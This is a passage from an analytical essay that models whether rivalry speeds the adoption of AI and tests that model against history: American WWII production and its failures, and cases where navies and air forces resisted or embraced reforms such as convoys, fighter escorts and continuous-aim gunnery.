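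*a* × *G* > *s* × *D*.

The table shows four cases, all with *D* = 10.

| Case | *G* | *a* | *s* | *a* × *G* | *s* × *D* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders bear most of the damage | 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 6 | 2 | Field now |
| The adopter bears most of the damage | 6 | 1 | 0.7 | 6 | 7 | Wait |
| The organization absorbs little | 6 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2 | Wait |
| The rivalry is weak | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2 | Wait |

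When outsiders bear most of the damage, both rivals field AI and neither gains an edge. Each ends up 2 units worse off than if both had waited, and outsiders suffer 16 units of damage. Alexander and Sullivan have reason to expect this outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy is to raise *s*, the share of the damage each adopter bears. With *G* at 6 and full absorption, regulators would have to raise that share above 60 percent before waiting became the better choice.

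Horowitz and Ding's arguments are mainly about *a*, the share of the possible edge that an adopter can absorb. Even if adopters bear only 20 percent of the damage, rivals will wait without any regulator stepping in, as long as they can absorb less than a third of that edge.

Real managers have to guess these numbers. The model also ignores learning. An organization may field a poor system now because using it is the only way to raise *a* later. But an organization that absorbs a system badly will probably have more accidents with it, so *D* may rise when *a* is low.

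### Four questions for the evidence

The two sides disagree most about whether pressure can raise absorption. In the third case, if an emergency made the organization reorganize quickly enough to raise *a* from 0.25 to 0.5, its gain would rise from 1.5 to 3, and it would field the system. An organization that got better results from the same equipment while under threat would be evidence of this effect. If the argument about wartime data is right, pressure could even lower *a*.

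Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Sullivan about who bears the losses caused by haste. They think the law can make adopters pay, while Sullivan thinks armies can leave much of the loss to others. Rivalry may change who bears these losses, because a government that protects companies from lawsuits during an emergency lowers *s* just when it wants them to hurry. It therefore matters who bore the losses when a rushed technology failed, and how long it took to make the responsible organization pay.

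Rivalry speeds up the adoption of a particular technology only if that technology affects who wins, or if the people in charge believe that it does. Two hospitals in one city may compete hard for patients, but few patients choose a hospital for its AI scribe, so *G* is small for that tool. Two companies can also compete hard to build the best model while their customers feel little pressure to use it.

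The last question is whether a few fast adopters matter more than the average one. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that startups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could out-compete everyone else. It concludes that Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast rests partly on a choice to remain cautious, and they too describe their thesis as partly a prescription. But one bold competitor could put those who remain cautious at a serious disadvantage.

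Suppose that in the model *G* is 6 and *s* is 0.2, but one rival absorbs the whole edge and the other only a quarter of it. If the fast rival fields AI and the slow one waits, the slow one loses 6. If the slow one fields AI too, it recovers 1.5 but bears 2 in damage, for a total loss of 6.5. The slow rival is therefore right to wait, though it still loses badly. In a market where such firms go bankrupt, AI could take over even if most of the old firms never learn to use it, but a public hospital or a ministry can lose in this way for decades and stay open.

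## What the Second World War sped up, and what failed in the rush

American industry in the Second World War is the strongest historical case for the view that a threat can compress years of change into months. Kokotajlo and his coauthors had it in mind when they imagined AI converting car factories to make robots. But the war mostly sped up the expansion of production, while the argument about AI is largely about how quickly organizations can absorb a new technology. The war also provides some evidence on absorption, and a good deal on what can go wrong when an organization hurries.

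### How quickly output grew

In May 1940, as the German army advanced into France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. American factories had made only about 2,000 military aircraft the year before. Ethan Ilzetzki recounts in *Learning by Necessity* (2023) that two leading economists estimated the country didn't have the capacity. But in 1944 alone, the industry produced roughly twice as many planes as Roosevelt had called for.

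These are approximate figures for American output:

| Year | Military aircraft | Merchant ships (million tons of carrying capacity) | Penicillin (billion units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 19,000 | 1 | almost none |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 8 | almost none |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 19 | 21 |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 16 | 1,663 |

Much of the shipping consisted of Liberty ships, slow cargo vessels that American yards built to a single simple design. Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* traces the design to British shipbuilders, who came to the United States in September 1940 with plans and the authority to order 60 freighters. The first Liberty ship took 244 days to build, but later ones typically took about six weeks. A yard in Richmond, California, finished some ships before the yard itself was complete. American yards delivered about 2,700 Liberty ships in all.

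Penicillin shows how much the length of a lag depends on where the count starts. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but a team at Oxford didn't show that penicillin could cure infected mice until 1940. Members of that team brought the mold to America in July 1941. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that it grew much better in a cheap by-product of corn processing, and companies learned to grow it in deep tanks instead of thousands of shallow bottles. Pfizer opened a large deep-tank plant in Brooklyn in March 1944, about sixteen years after Fleming's discovery but less than three years after the mold reached America.

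Penicillin was also easy for doctors to adopt. They already gave injections, and an infected soldier often recovered within days, so hospitals could get most of the benefit without reorganizing. While the drug was scarce, a committee of physicians rationed the civilian supply and collected patients' results, so rationing also helped test the drug. The main obstacle was supply, which money and engineering could increase.

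### From order to full output at Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, a favorite example of what American industry could do, took more than three years to reach a rate of one bomber an hour.

In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited Consolidated Aircraft's San Diego factory, which built the B-24, a four-engine bomber. He thought the workers put each plane together as a tailor cuts and fits a suit. He proposed making B-24s the way Ford made cars, on a moving line with interchangeable parts. That spring, builders cleared the site for a new plant, which the federal government paid for.

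Production at Ford's plant began in November 1941, according to the Ann Arbor District Library, but the first B-24 did not come off the line until ten months later. Some accounts count an earlier plane, from May 1942, as the first. The plant had more floor space for making aircraft than Consolidated, Douglas and Boeing combined, but Ford still had to find the tools and workers to fill it.

Ford's own method caused much of the delay. The assembly line depended on a fixed design, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history by The Henry Ford museum. A car maker could spend months preparing tools for one part because it would then make hundreds of thousands of identical copies. But the Army kept changing the B-24, partly in response to combat, and each change required slow, expensive updates to the line. Critics began calling the plant "Will it Run". Harry Truman, then the senator leading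 an investigation into waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and again in February 1943. Ford's managers blamed the design changes, but Truman was not impressed.

Workers were hard to keep as well. The plant stood on farmland with little housing nearby. The government approved a new town for the workers in August 1942 but cut it back to temporary housing in October. The first dormitories opened in February 1943, when the plant already employed about 37,000 people. In the worst months, workers quit at a rate of 50 percent a month. Ford agreed in April 1943 to move some of the work to other manufacturers.

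The Army dealt with the design problem across the industry by buying standardized planes and making the latest changes at separate modification centers, so production lines could keep running. Ford had also divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and 69 subassemblies. By April 1944 the plant was completing a B-24 every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford's *Ford Motor Company Manual Containing Material Control Flow Chart*. The same museum's *Flow Chart for B-24 Production at the Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944* gives a wartime total of 8,685. That total includes nearly 1,900 kits, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*.

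Willow Run took about 39 months from Sorensen's visit to reach full speed. The economist Alexander Field, in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), dates the peak of American economic mobilization to November 1943, so the plant reached full speed five months after the peak. It made its last bomber in June 1945.

Ford knew more about mass production than any aircraft company, yet it started producing aircraft later than most of them and needed their help. North American Aviation had an assembly line running in Dallas by May 1942. Ford had to learn about aircraft and the aircraft companies had to learn about assembly lines, and neither learned as easily as Sorensen had hoped. A company that understands AI very well may have similar trouble when it tries to run a hospital.

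### What made the speed possible

Manufacturers that built bomber plants knew the government would buy the bombers. Under most aircraft contracts, the government repaid the manufacturer's audited costs and added a fee for each plane. Firms could expand without much fear of bankruptcy, but they had little reason to be thrifty. By the end of the war, the law limited their markup to 4 percent, so a firm at the limit could lose profit by cutting its costs.

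The government also paid for many of the factories. By Field's estimate, government-owned plant and equipment added about 8 percent to the private capital of American manufacturing in 1941 and about 50 percent in 1944. The government also stopped civilian car production in February 1942 and rationed steel, copper and aluminum so that military producers got them first. An insurer adopting AI today can't get the government to divert computers to it from its competitors or to cover its losses if the project fails.

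Many of the designs predated the emergency. The B-17 bomber first flew in 1935 and the B-24 in 1939. Prewar planning for production was much weaker. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* (Craven and Cate, 1955) describes how the War Department sought approval from 1927 for "educational orders", small contracts that would let manufacturers practice making unfamiliar weapons. Officials expected toolmaking to cause serious delays, but the mobilization plans assumed such modest needs that they were of little use for the expansion of 1939 and 1940.

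Idle workers helped raise production at first. American unemployment in 1940 was between 10 and 15 percent, depending on whether people in government relief jobs are counted. But according to Ilzetzki, the economy was close to full employment by the time the United States entered the war in December 1941. Field adds that by then the country had done barely 5 percent of its defense spending for the period from 1940 to the end of the war, and had built only one in twelve of its wartime aircraft. The biggest increases in production therefore came when labor was scarce, and employers had to recruit women, teenagers and older people who had not been looking for factory jobs.

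### Whether the rush made factories more productive

More workers and buildings will produce more aircraft even if managers learn nothing. Economists therefore look at total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital together, to find out whether pressure made the factories themselves more efficient.

Economists had long known that wartime plants needed fewer hours of work per plane as they built more planes, which they called learning by doing. But officials tended to give orders to the plants they expected to deliver, so a plant may have built more planes because it was already efficient. In monthly records from 61 plants, Ilzetzki found that production lines that gained more experience had already been more productive the year before.

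He got around the problem by looking at why orders changed. After Pearl Harbor, for instance, the military wanted more bombers for strategic reasons that had nothing to do with the efficiency of any one plant. He therefore predicted demand at each plant from the output of all the other plants making the same type of aircraft. When demand for a plant's aircraft rose by 10 percent, its output per hour of labor rose by about 3 percent within a year, and its total factor productivity rose by a similar amount.

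Productivity rose most at the plants that were already closest to full capacity. Ilzetzki compared plants that, early in the war, were using their buildings for an unusually large part of the week with plants that had more capacity to spare. After the same increase in demand, the busier plants' gain in output per hour was 60 percent larger, and their gain in total factor productivity was twice as large. He calls this "learning by necessity". A plant that is already full can't meet a new order by adding a shift, so it has to find a better method.

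Factories moved from custom work to production lines. The busier ones also sent more work to outside plants and did more to keep workers from missing shifts. At Boeing's plant in Seattle, managers abolished the central storeroom for finished parts, kept only small stocks near the work, and divided assembly into many more sections so that people could work on the same plane without getting in each other's way. Output per hour on the B-17 more than tripled between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war. The workforce became less skilled over the same period, as experienced men left or became supervisors and newcomers with little factory experience replaced them. So the improvement probably owed more to how the work was organized than to the workers' skill.

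This is the best wartime evidence that pressure can raise absorption, because the plants got more out of the labor and floor space they had. But aircraft makers could copy mass production from car makers, who had used it for decades, and some hired managers from the car industry to do it. No managers have decades of experience running hospitals with AI. The aircraft industry was also young, with firms founded in 1927 on average, and may have been about to adopt mass production anyway. Managers also got quick feedback because every plant reported each month how many hours had gone into its latest plane, while hospitals can't count missed diagnoses as easily.

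The labor needed to build a Liberty ship fell by roughly half during the war, and economists treated this as a classic example of learning. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used wartime records of investment and ship quality to reexamine the gains. He found that learning explained much less of the improvement once he accounted for the cranes, buildings and other equipment that the yards acquired. He also found evidence that the yards achieved part of the labor savings by building worse ships.

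Field goes further and argues that the war made American manufacturing as a whole less productive. He calculates that its total factor productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, or about 9 percent in all, after growing by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. The war forced factories to switch suddenly to products they didn't know how to make, then to switch back. Materials ran short, so firms hoarded them and production stopped and started. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) summarizes the conventional story that Field's account contradicts, in which the war laid the basis for decades of prosperity in American manufacturing.

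Field and Ilzetzki could both be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a plant learns to build a B-24 in 12,000 hours of labor instead of 24,000. It then switches to the larger B-29 and cuts the labor for each one from 60,000 hours to 30,000. Productivity has doubled on each plane. But if one B-29 is worth two B-24s, the plant now spends 15,000 hours on the equivalent of a B-24, up from 12,000 before the switch. If a B-29 is worth three B-24s, the figure is 10,000 hours and the plant has improved.

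Ilzetzki's method compares the same model over time, so it leaves out the cost of changing models. Field's method includes that cost, but it requires him to estimate what new weapons were worth. He points out that a B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24, and no market existed to show whether it was three times as good. Wartime government economists assumed that munitions prices were flat. Field uses consumer prices instead, which is also questionable for bombers, and the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced. Comparing 1941 with 1948 avoids most of this difficulty because both were largely peacetime years. That comparison is stronger evidence for the claim that the war left no lasting productivity gain than for the claim that factories were inefficient in 1944.

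Field also argues, independently of these numbers, that most of what workers learned was specific to one product, such as heavy bombers, which hardly anyone was ordering by 1946. Businesses adopting AI could face a similar problem if they have to replace each system soon after their staff have learned to use it.

The war's effect on research lasted longer. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, a new federal agency, signed thousands of contracts with companies and universities. Gross and Sampat report in *Inventing the Endless Frontier* (2020) that it spent ten to a hundred times as much as the government had spent before. In the published version of that study, *America, Jump-Started* (2023), they find that the contracts created clusters of high-technology firms and jobs across the country, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention also shifted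 permanently toward the fields the agency had funded. Because this evidence relies heavily on comparing places and technologies that got more of the money with those that got less, it is better evidence about the direction of American invention than about its total amount. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn against assuming that the wartime approach would work in other settings.

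### Hulls that cracked and engines that caught fire

Shipyards had traditionally joined steel plates with rivets, but wartime yards welded them because welding was faster and new workers could learn it sooner. In January 1943 the *Schenectady*, a new tanker, broke almost in two while tied up in calm water in Portland, Oregon. Liberty ships had also begun to crack.

The Secretary of the Navy appointed a board to investigate that April. By its final count, 970 of nearly 4,700 welded merchant ships, including Liberty ships and tankers, had suffered fractures. Eight were total losses, and 26 people died.

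The steel turned brittle in cold water, a problem that engineers of the time did not fully understand. Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, helped show that temperature was important. Cracks often began at the square corners of the cargo hatches, where stress was concentrated. A crack in a riveted hull might stop at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull was one continuous piece of steel, so a crack could run right around it. Yards rounded and reinforced the hatch corners and riveted on strips to stop cracks from spreading. They made most of these changes in 1943 and 1944, so the main repairs took one to two years.

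A longer trial might have revealed the problem, but only if it had included winter voyages in the North Atlantic. Meanwhile, German submarines were sinking Allied merchant ships, more than a thousand in 1942. Eight ships look like a small loss in exchange for having thousands more. The sailors had little say in the decision, though many might well have agreed with it.

The B-29 was riskier. It was larger than any earlier mass-produced American bomber, and the Army ordered hundreds before the first one flew in September 1942. The engines overheated, partly because designers had enclosed them tightly to reduce drag, which left too little air to cool them. Parts of the engines were made of a magnesium alloy that could burn through the wing once it caught fire. In February 1943 an engine fire caused the second prototype to crash into a meatpacking plant in Seattle, killing all 11 people on board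 and about 20 on the ground.

Production continued while engineers looked for a fix. By the end of 1943 the Army had received nearly 100 B-29s, but only about 15 were fit to fly. Mechanics spent March and April of 1944 modifying planes outdoors in Kansas, often in snow, so that the first units could leave for Asia. They improved the flow of air and oil around the hottest parts of the engines. On the first combat mission, in June 1944, 98 planes took off and five crashed, none because of enemy action. The B-29 had entered combat 16 months after the Seattle crash, but crews still had to replace engine parts often, and fires continued until the end of the war.

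Inspection could fail in less experimental work too. In 1943 Truman's committee confirmed that a subsidiary of the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright had delivered defective engines. By March 1944 the committee was satisfied that the company was inspecting its engines properly. Historians of the aircraft industry regard such cases as rare, so rushing production doesn't seem to have ruined quality in general.

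### A torpedo that peacetime failed to test

The Navy developed the Mark 14 torpedo in the 1930s and had years to find its faults, so it doesn't belong among the failures of wartime haste, though it is sometimes included. American submarines carried it into the war in December 1941. One of them, the *Sargo*, fired 13 torpedoes on its first patrol and hit nothing.

The torpedo had three faults, and each helped conceal the others. It ran about ten feet deeper than its setting, so it often passed under the target. Its magnetic exploder, which was supposed to set off the warhead underneath a ship, sometimes went off early and sometimes not at all. A square hit could jam the firing pin before it set off the explosive, so correcting the depth led to more duds because it produced more direct hits.

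Torpedoes cost about $10,000 each, and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had been reluctant to destroy them in tests. Before the war it tried the magnetic exploder with a live warhead only twice, both times against an old submarine in 1926, and the exploder worked once. Tests of the torpedo's depth used practice heads lighter than real warheads.

When submarine captains complained, the Bureau blamed their aim. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in western Australia, had torpedoes fired through a fishing net, and the holes showed how deep they ran. The Bureau accepted the result about six weeks later. Admiral Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic exploder in June 1943. The next month the *Tinosa* crippled a large Japanese tanker, moved into an ideal position and fired nine more torpedoes, all of which hit without exploding. Lockwood's staff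 then fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropped warheads from a crane. By the autumn, when the Navy had been at war for about 21 months, they had a stronger and lighter firing pin.

The Navy developed this torpedo slowly but did not use the time to test it realistically, so the slow pace did not make it safe. Epic's sepsis alarm similarly looked accurate until hospitals used it. War exposed the torpedo's faults within weeks, but the people who could correct them did not have to go to sea with it, and the submarine crews who did had no authority over the Bureau. The improvised tests succeeded largely because an admiral was willing to run them without the Bureau's help.

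### The proximity fuze

The same navy also quickly got a complicated weapon to work, the proximity fuze. Before then, gunners firing at an aircraft had to guess how long a shell would take to reach it and set a timer to match. The proximity fuze contained a tiny radio that sensed when the shell was near its target and made the shell explode. British scientists had the idea early in the war, and an American group under the physicist Merle Tuve began work in August 1940, later with money from the Office of Scientific Research and Development.

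The fuze's radio used glass vacuum tubes, which had to withstand up to about 20,000 times the force of gravity when the gun fired. Tuve's group put tubes into shells, fired them straight up over a field, and dug them out to see what had broken. The group could change the design and fire again within days. In January 1942, about half the shells in a Navy test worked, and the Navy decided to begin production. In August, the cruiser *Cleveland* used the fuze to shoot down all three pilotless planes sent against it in a trial. In January 1943, 29 months after Tuve's group had started, the cruiser *Helena* used the fuze to destroy a Japanese bomber. Manufacturers had made about 22 million fuzes by the end of the war.

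The Navy accepted a fuze that worked only half the time. Most ordinary anti-aircraft shells missed anyway, so a dud left the gunners little worse off. A shell that exploded inside the gun would have been much worse, so the designers built in safety devices to prevent it. The laboratory also sent scientists to the Pacific, including the physicist James Van Allen, to show gunners how to use the fuze and find out how it performed.

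Tuve's group was in as much of a hurry as anyone in the B-29 program, but it could test more because each extra shell cost little and showed the result right away. The Bureau of Ordnance, by contrast, thought it couldn't spare torpedoes for testing. A software company can test an AI programming tool somewhat as Tuve tested tubes, by running the code it writes thousands of times before a customer sees it. A hospital can try a sepsis alarm on old records, but it can find out whether doctors will respond properly only by using the alarm on patients.

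### How the armed forces learned to use what they had

Factories delivered weapons faster than the armed forces learned to use them. The B-29 is the clearest example. Crews had trained to bomb factories from about 30,000 feet, but clouds and very strong winds over Japan made their bombing inaccurate, and the long climb strained the engines. The bombers achieved relatively little until March 1945, nine months after their first mission, when General Curtis LeMay sent them in low at night with firebombs. This was absorption as defined here, because the Air Forces got much more destruction out of nearly the same aircraft. It happened because a commander under pressure for results abandoned the method the Army had designed the plane for.

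The first of these raids on Tokyo killed about 100,000 people, most of them civilians. LeMay had thought he might lose many crews because of the change, but 14 of the 279 bombers that reached the city were lost. The new method made the bomber more effective and put less strain on its engines, while nearly all of the harm fell on the people being bombed.

At home, the government took on most of the manufacturers' financial risk. Taxpayers paid for Willow Run during the months when it made hardly any bombers, and contractors that delivered late could still recover their costs. In the earlier model, such contracts made *s*, the adopter's share of the damage, small. Government inspectors and Truman's committee could embarrass a careless firm, but an aircraft company did not have to worry about passengers choosing another airline. The contracts did not compensate sailors, test pilots and the workers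 in the Seattle meatpacking plant for the risks they bore.

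## Why armed forces have resisted new technology while losing

Mortal danger alone does not seem to be enough to make an institution change quickly. Within two months of taking command, General LeMay changed how the B-29s bombed Japan, but other commanders have kept to a failing method much longer while the enemy destroyed their ships and aircraft.

### The Royal Navy and convoys

In a convoy, merchant ships sail as a group protected by warships. The Royal Navy had used convoys in the age of sail and had escorted troopships since 1914, but in early 1917 most merchant ships still sailed alone. On 1 February Germany announced that it would resume unrestricted submarine attacks on shipping. Its submarines sank 464,599 tons that month, 507,001 in March and 834,549 in April, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

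The Admiralty thought that a convoy would be a bigger target, that merchant captains couldn't keep formation, and that ports would clog when all the ships arrived together. It also believed it had too few escorts. Official figures showed about 2,500 arrivals at British ports each week and as many departures, which made the losses look small and convoys look impossible. But those figures included small coastal vessels, and only 120 to 140 of the weekly arrivals were ocean-going ships. Roads to the Great War (2022) credits two officers, Reginald Henderson and Kenneth Dewar, with discovering the error.

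By then the Navy had a working example of convoys. The French had insisted on escorts for ships carrying coal to France, and Weapons and Warfare puts losses in those convoys at 0.19 percent in April, compared with 25 percent elsewhere. That comparison overstates the benefit of convoys, because the coal ships made only a short crossing.

On 25 April the prime minister, David Lloyd George, announced that he would visit the Admiralty in five days to investigate its methods. Weapons and Warfare reports that Admiral Duff, who ran the anti-submarine division, recommended convoys the next day, and that his superiors agreed the day after. Historians still dispute how much the visit mattered. Duff said the losses had changed his mind, and the United States had just entered the war and had destroyers it could lend.

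Regular ocean convoys began in June. Submarines had sunk 226 ships of over 500 tons in April, but worldwide losses fell to 87 in September. A later naval staff study counted 83,958 sailings in convoy in home waters, with 257 ships lost to submarines. A convoy is hardly easier to find than a single ship, so grouping ships together left submarines searching mostly empty sea. Any submarine that did find a convoy had to attack near its escorts. Better weapons also helped. According to Weapons and Warfare, the British used 200 depth charges a month in 1917 and 500 in 1918.

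The Admiralty took nearly three months to accept convoys after the German announcement, while submarines sank 1.8 million tons of shipping. It could have started convoys with ships it already had, so the delay was mainly a failure of absorption.

### American bombers without escorts

The United States entered the Second World War planning to send bombers over enemy territory without fighter escorts. Lesher's *The Evolution of Long-Range Escort Doctrine in World War II* attributes this to a belief among Army planners that the B-17 was invincible. One obvious way to extend a fighter's range was a drop tank, an external fuel tank that the pilot releases before fighting. The blog Chicago Boyz, citing Air Force historians, says that General Henry Arnold, who later commanded the wartime air forces, forbade work on drop tanks in February 1939, officially for safety reasons.

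On 13 June 1943, 60 B-17s attacked Kiel, Germany. German fighters waited until the American escorts ran short of fuel and turned home, then shot down 22 of the bombers, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *AAF Fighter Escort*. The Americans lost 60 of 376 bombers over Schweinfurt and Regensburg in August, and 60 of 291 in a second raid on Schweinfurt on 14 October. At the loss rate of that second raid, a crew would have had about a one-in-three chance of surviving the first five missions of a 25-mission tour.

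The Army first tried using another bomber as an escort, a B-17 with extra guns and armor, but it was too heavy to keep up with the others once they had dropped their bombs. In mid-1943, Arnold ordered his deputy, Barney Giles, to find an effective escort. After the October raid, the Army gave fighters priority in production, and Arnold sent Britain every P-38 and P-47 fighter group that was going overseas, as Weapons and Warfare recounts. The P-51 Mustang, which had enough range once it carried a British-designed engine and drop tanks, joined them in December and reached Berlin in March 1944.

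Gene Pfeffer, writing for Warfare History Network, denies that ignorance or hubris caused the delay. Engineers had reason to think that a fighter with enough fuel to reach Berlin would be too heavy to win a fight there. The Mustang with its new engine had first flown only in October 1942, and factories needed time to produce it. But these reasons don't explain why the Army neglected drop tanks, which were much simpler.

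### A better way to aim, in peacetime

The US Navy resisted a gunnery reform around 1900, when it faced no comparable danger. The historian Elting Morison (1950) chose to study the episode because a navy is isolated and orderly enough to show clearly how a society responds to change.

Naval gunners used to set the gun at a fixed angle and wait for the ship's roll to bring the sights onto the target. In 1898 Percy Scott, a British captain, noticed that one of his gunners was moving the gun up and down to compensate for the roll. Scott changed the gears so all his gunners could keep their guns on the target. He also mounted the telescopic sight so the recoil no longer drove it into the gunner's eye, and he had the men practice daily on a small moving target. The method became known as continuous-aim firing.

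William Sims, an American lieutenant, learned the method from Scott in China and sent 13 reports about it to Washington over two years. Officials ignored the first ones. When Sims began sending copies to other officers, the Bureau of Ordnance replied that the method was impossible because five men could not move a gun fast enough to offset the ship's roll. The Bureau had tested this on land, where the men had to move the gun's whole weight. At sea, the gun's inertia helps hold it steady while the ship moves around it. Officials then accused Sims of falsifying evidence.

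Sims wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in late 1902 and made him inspector of target practice. Continuous-aim firing was standard by 1905, according to the University of Houston. In 1899, five American ships had fired for five minutes each at a target 1,600 yards away and hit it twice in total. In 1905, a single gunner scored 15 hits in one minute at the same range.

The Navy had recently beaten Spain with the old gunnery method, although only 121 of its 9,500 shots hit. Morison thinks officers resisted mainly because they sensed that new weapons would upset the order of their society. They were right, since gunnery officers soon gained influence and promotions. Morison was Sims's son-in-law, and critics find his portrait of Sims too admiring. But he concedes that Sims's abusive tone made it hard for his opponents to give way.

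### Posen and Rosen on what makes armed forces change

Barry Posen's 1984 book on France, Britain and Germany between the world wars compared two theories (MIT Security Studies Program, *The Sources of Military Doctrine*). Organization theory predicts that armed forces will keep doing what they know, because familiar routines reduce uncertainty. Balance of power theory predicts that states will respond to threats. Posen combined the two, arguing that civilian leaders intervene and force a change when they become alarmed. They often rely on a maverick officer for expertise, as Griffin explains in *Military Innovation Studies* (2017).

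Convoys fit Posen's theory well, with Lloyd George as the alarmed civilian and Henderson as the maverick. The gunnery case has a civilian and a maverick, Roosevelt and Sims, but no imminent threat. The bomber escorts fit less well because Arnold was a general. In June 1943 Robert Lovett, the civilian in charge of air matters at the War Department, urged him to find an escort, but Arnold didn't need a civilian to overrule him. Steven Sloan (1994), in *The Revolution in Military Affairs and the Politics of Innovation*, says that no major innovation in the US Navy supports the theory. Gunnery looks like an exception, unless doing an old job better doesn't count as a major innovation.

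In *Winning the Next War*, Stephen Rosen (1991) argues that lasting change comes from inside the military. In peacetime, respected senior officers develop a new idea of how to win, then create a path to promotion for younger officers who practice it. Civilians can speed this up but rarely control who gets promoted. President Kennedy pressed the Army to take up counterinsurgency, but officers who specialized in it didn't advance, and the Army changed little.

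Rosen thinks wartime innovation usually comes late, because a force first has to work out which results show that it is winning. The British Army of the First World War could judge the value of tanks only after it began to measure success by how many men an attack required. By the time an army has found the right measure, collected the data and reorganized, the war may be nearly over.

The miscounted ships are good evidence for Rosen's point about measurement, but the Admiralty corrected the mistake in time to affect the war. The bombers fit his expectation of delay, though measurement explains only part of it. Missing bombers were easy to count, but it was much harder to tell whether the bombing hurt Germany enough to justify the losses. Rosen writes that Arnold "got lucky", partly because of how the Germans responded. A fighter had to drop its extra fuel tanks before it fought, so the Germans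 could have shortened the escorts' range by attacking them early, but they pulled their own fighters back instead.

Rosen's account of promotion fits naval gunnery poorly, because the promotions came after Roosevelt intervened. Rosen could call both gunnery and convoys "reform", his term for better performance of an accepted mission. That would protect his theory, but the theory would then explain little about two of the three cases.

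In his lecture notes *Submarine Warfare* (2005), Harvey Sapolsky finds that neither theory explains the US Navy's success against Soviet submarines in the Cold War, since the change was not slow and no civilian intervention was visible.

Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel, argues in *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Rosen's limits on wartime innovation no longer apply. Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned systems in February 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion. But a separate branch also gives drone officers a career, which Rosen says lasting change requires, so the example counts against Rosen's timetable more than his explanation.

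### How the British learned to fight submarines

The Royal Navy and Royal Air Force learned much faster during the second war against German submarines. Scientists helped them by studying operations statistically, a practice that became known as operational research. It had a precedent in April 1917, during the convoy crisis, when Lloyd George installed a railway statistician at the Admiralty to find out what was happening to ships at sea (David Waters, *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, 2023).

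In 1941 British aircrews dropped depth charges set to explode about 100 feet down, on the assumption that a submarine would see the aircraft and dive. The physicist E. J. Williams found that a submarine with time to go that deep had also had time to move, so the aircrew no longer knew where to aim. They had the best chance of hitting a submarine that was still near the surface, but the charges exploded too far below it to do much damage. The air force moved to shallower settings, eventually 25 feet, and its attacks became several times as deadly with the same aircraft and explosives.

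Patrick Blackett's group at the Admiralty then studied the size of convoys and found that those averaging 32 ships had lost 2.5 percent of their ships, while those averaging 54 had lost 1.1 percent. Part of the explanation is that, if ships keep the same spacing, a convoy's perimeter grows only with the square root of the number of ships, so a convoy with four times as many ships has only twice the perimeter to guard. The Admiralty had preferred smaller convoys, but it began to allow larger ones in 1943.

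Officers also tested tactics ashore. Geoffrey Sloan (2019) describes how the Western Approaches Tactical Unit, set up in Liverpool in 1942, challenged existing policy and taught new methods to escort officers, even though it belonged to a centralized and hierarchical Admiralty. The staff played out convoy battles on a floor marked as a grid. In one early game, they worked out that submarines were slipping into convoys from behind and devised a search pattern to catch them.

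The US Navy faced the same submarines but at first refused the help of civilian scientists, who had to appeal to President Franklin Roosevelt in 1941, according to Sapolsky. Better methods also took time to affect the whole campaign. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Hell's Highway* reports that the Allies lost 108 ships, or 627,377 tons, in March 1943. The Germans withdrew from the North Atlantic two months later, after the Allies added more escorts and long-range aircraft.

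### Why caution is often right

Most new ideas for winning a war are bad, although historians remember the reformers who turned out to be right. During the First World War, the US Naval Consulting Board received about 110,000 suggestions from the public. It judged about 110 worth developing, and one went into production. The British tried to train sea lions to follow submarines, but the animals tended to follow fish instead.

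Suppose a navy receives 1,000 proposals, of which 10 would work, and its quick review accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad. It would then adopt 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones. Many of its officers would learn to distrust innovation, usually with good reason, because most of the ideas they saw adopted would fail.

Armed forces also need thousands of people to do the same thing in the same way. Mitchell's *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation* quotes Rosen's remark that organizations "are designed not to change". Enthusiasm for a new device can be as dangerous as resistance to it. Before 1939 the Royal Navy relied on asdic, an early form of sonar, to find submarines. But *Some Strategic Lessons To Be Drawn From The Second World War* points out that asdic was almost useless against a submarine on the surface, where many attacks had taken place in the previous war.

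Armed forces that seem stubborn are sometimes choosing between dangers. Critics blame the US Navy for not organizing convoys along the East Coast in early 1942. Sapolsky replies that the Navy was also fighting Japan, that the Army controlled the long-range patrol aircraft, and that the Navy lost none of the troopships it guarded.

This defense is weaker for the gunnery reform and the convoys, because both could have been tested easily. The Bureau of Ordnance could have tried Scott's gears on a ship, and the Admiralty could have sailed a trial convoy in February. The Bureau made much the same mistake with the Mark 14 torpedo 40 years later.

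### When danger is enough

British submarine hunters had several advantages that the convoy reformers of early 1917 lacked. Each attack on a submarine produced some evidence within hours, and a commander who trusted the scientists could order a new depth setting the next day. The aircrews kept their jobs and flew the same patrols. In early 1917, the Admiralty had misleading figures, and the officers who knew they were misleading couldn't order convoys.

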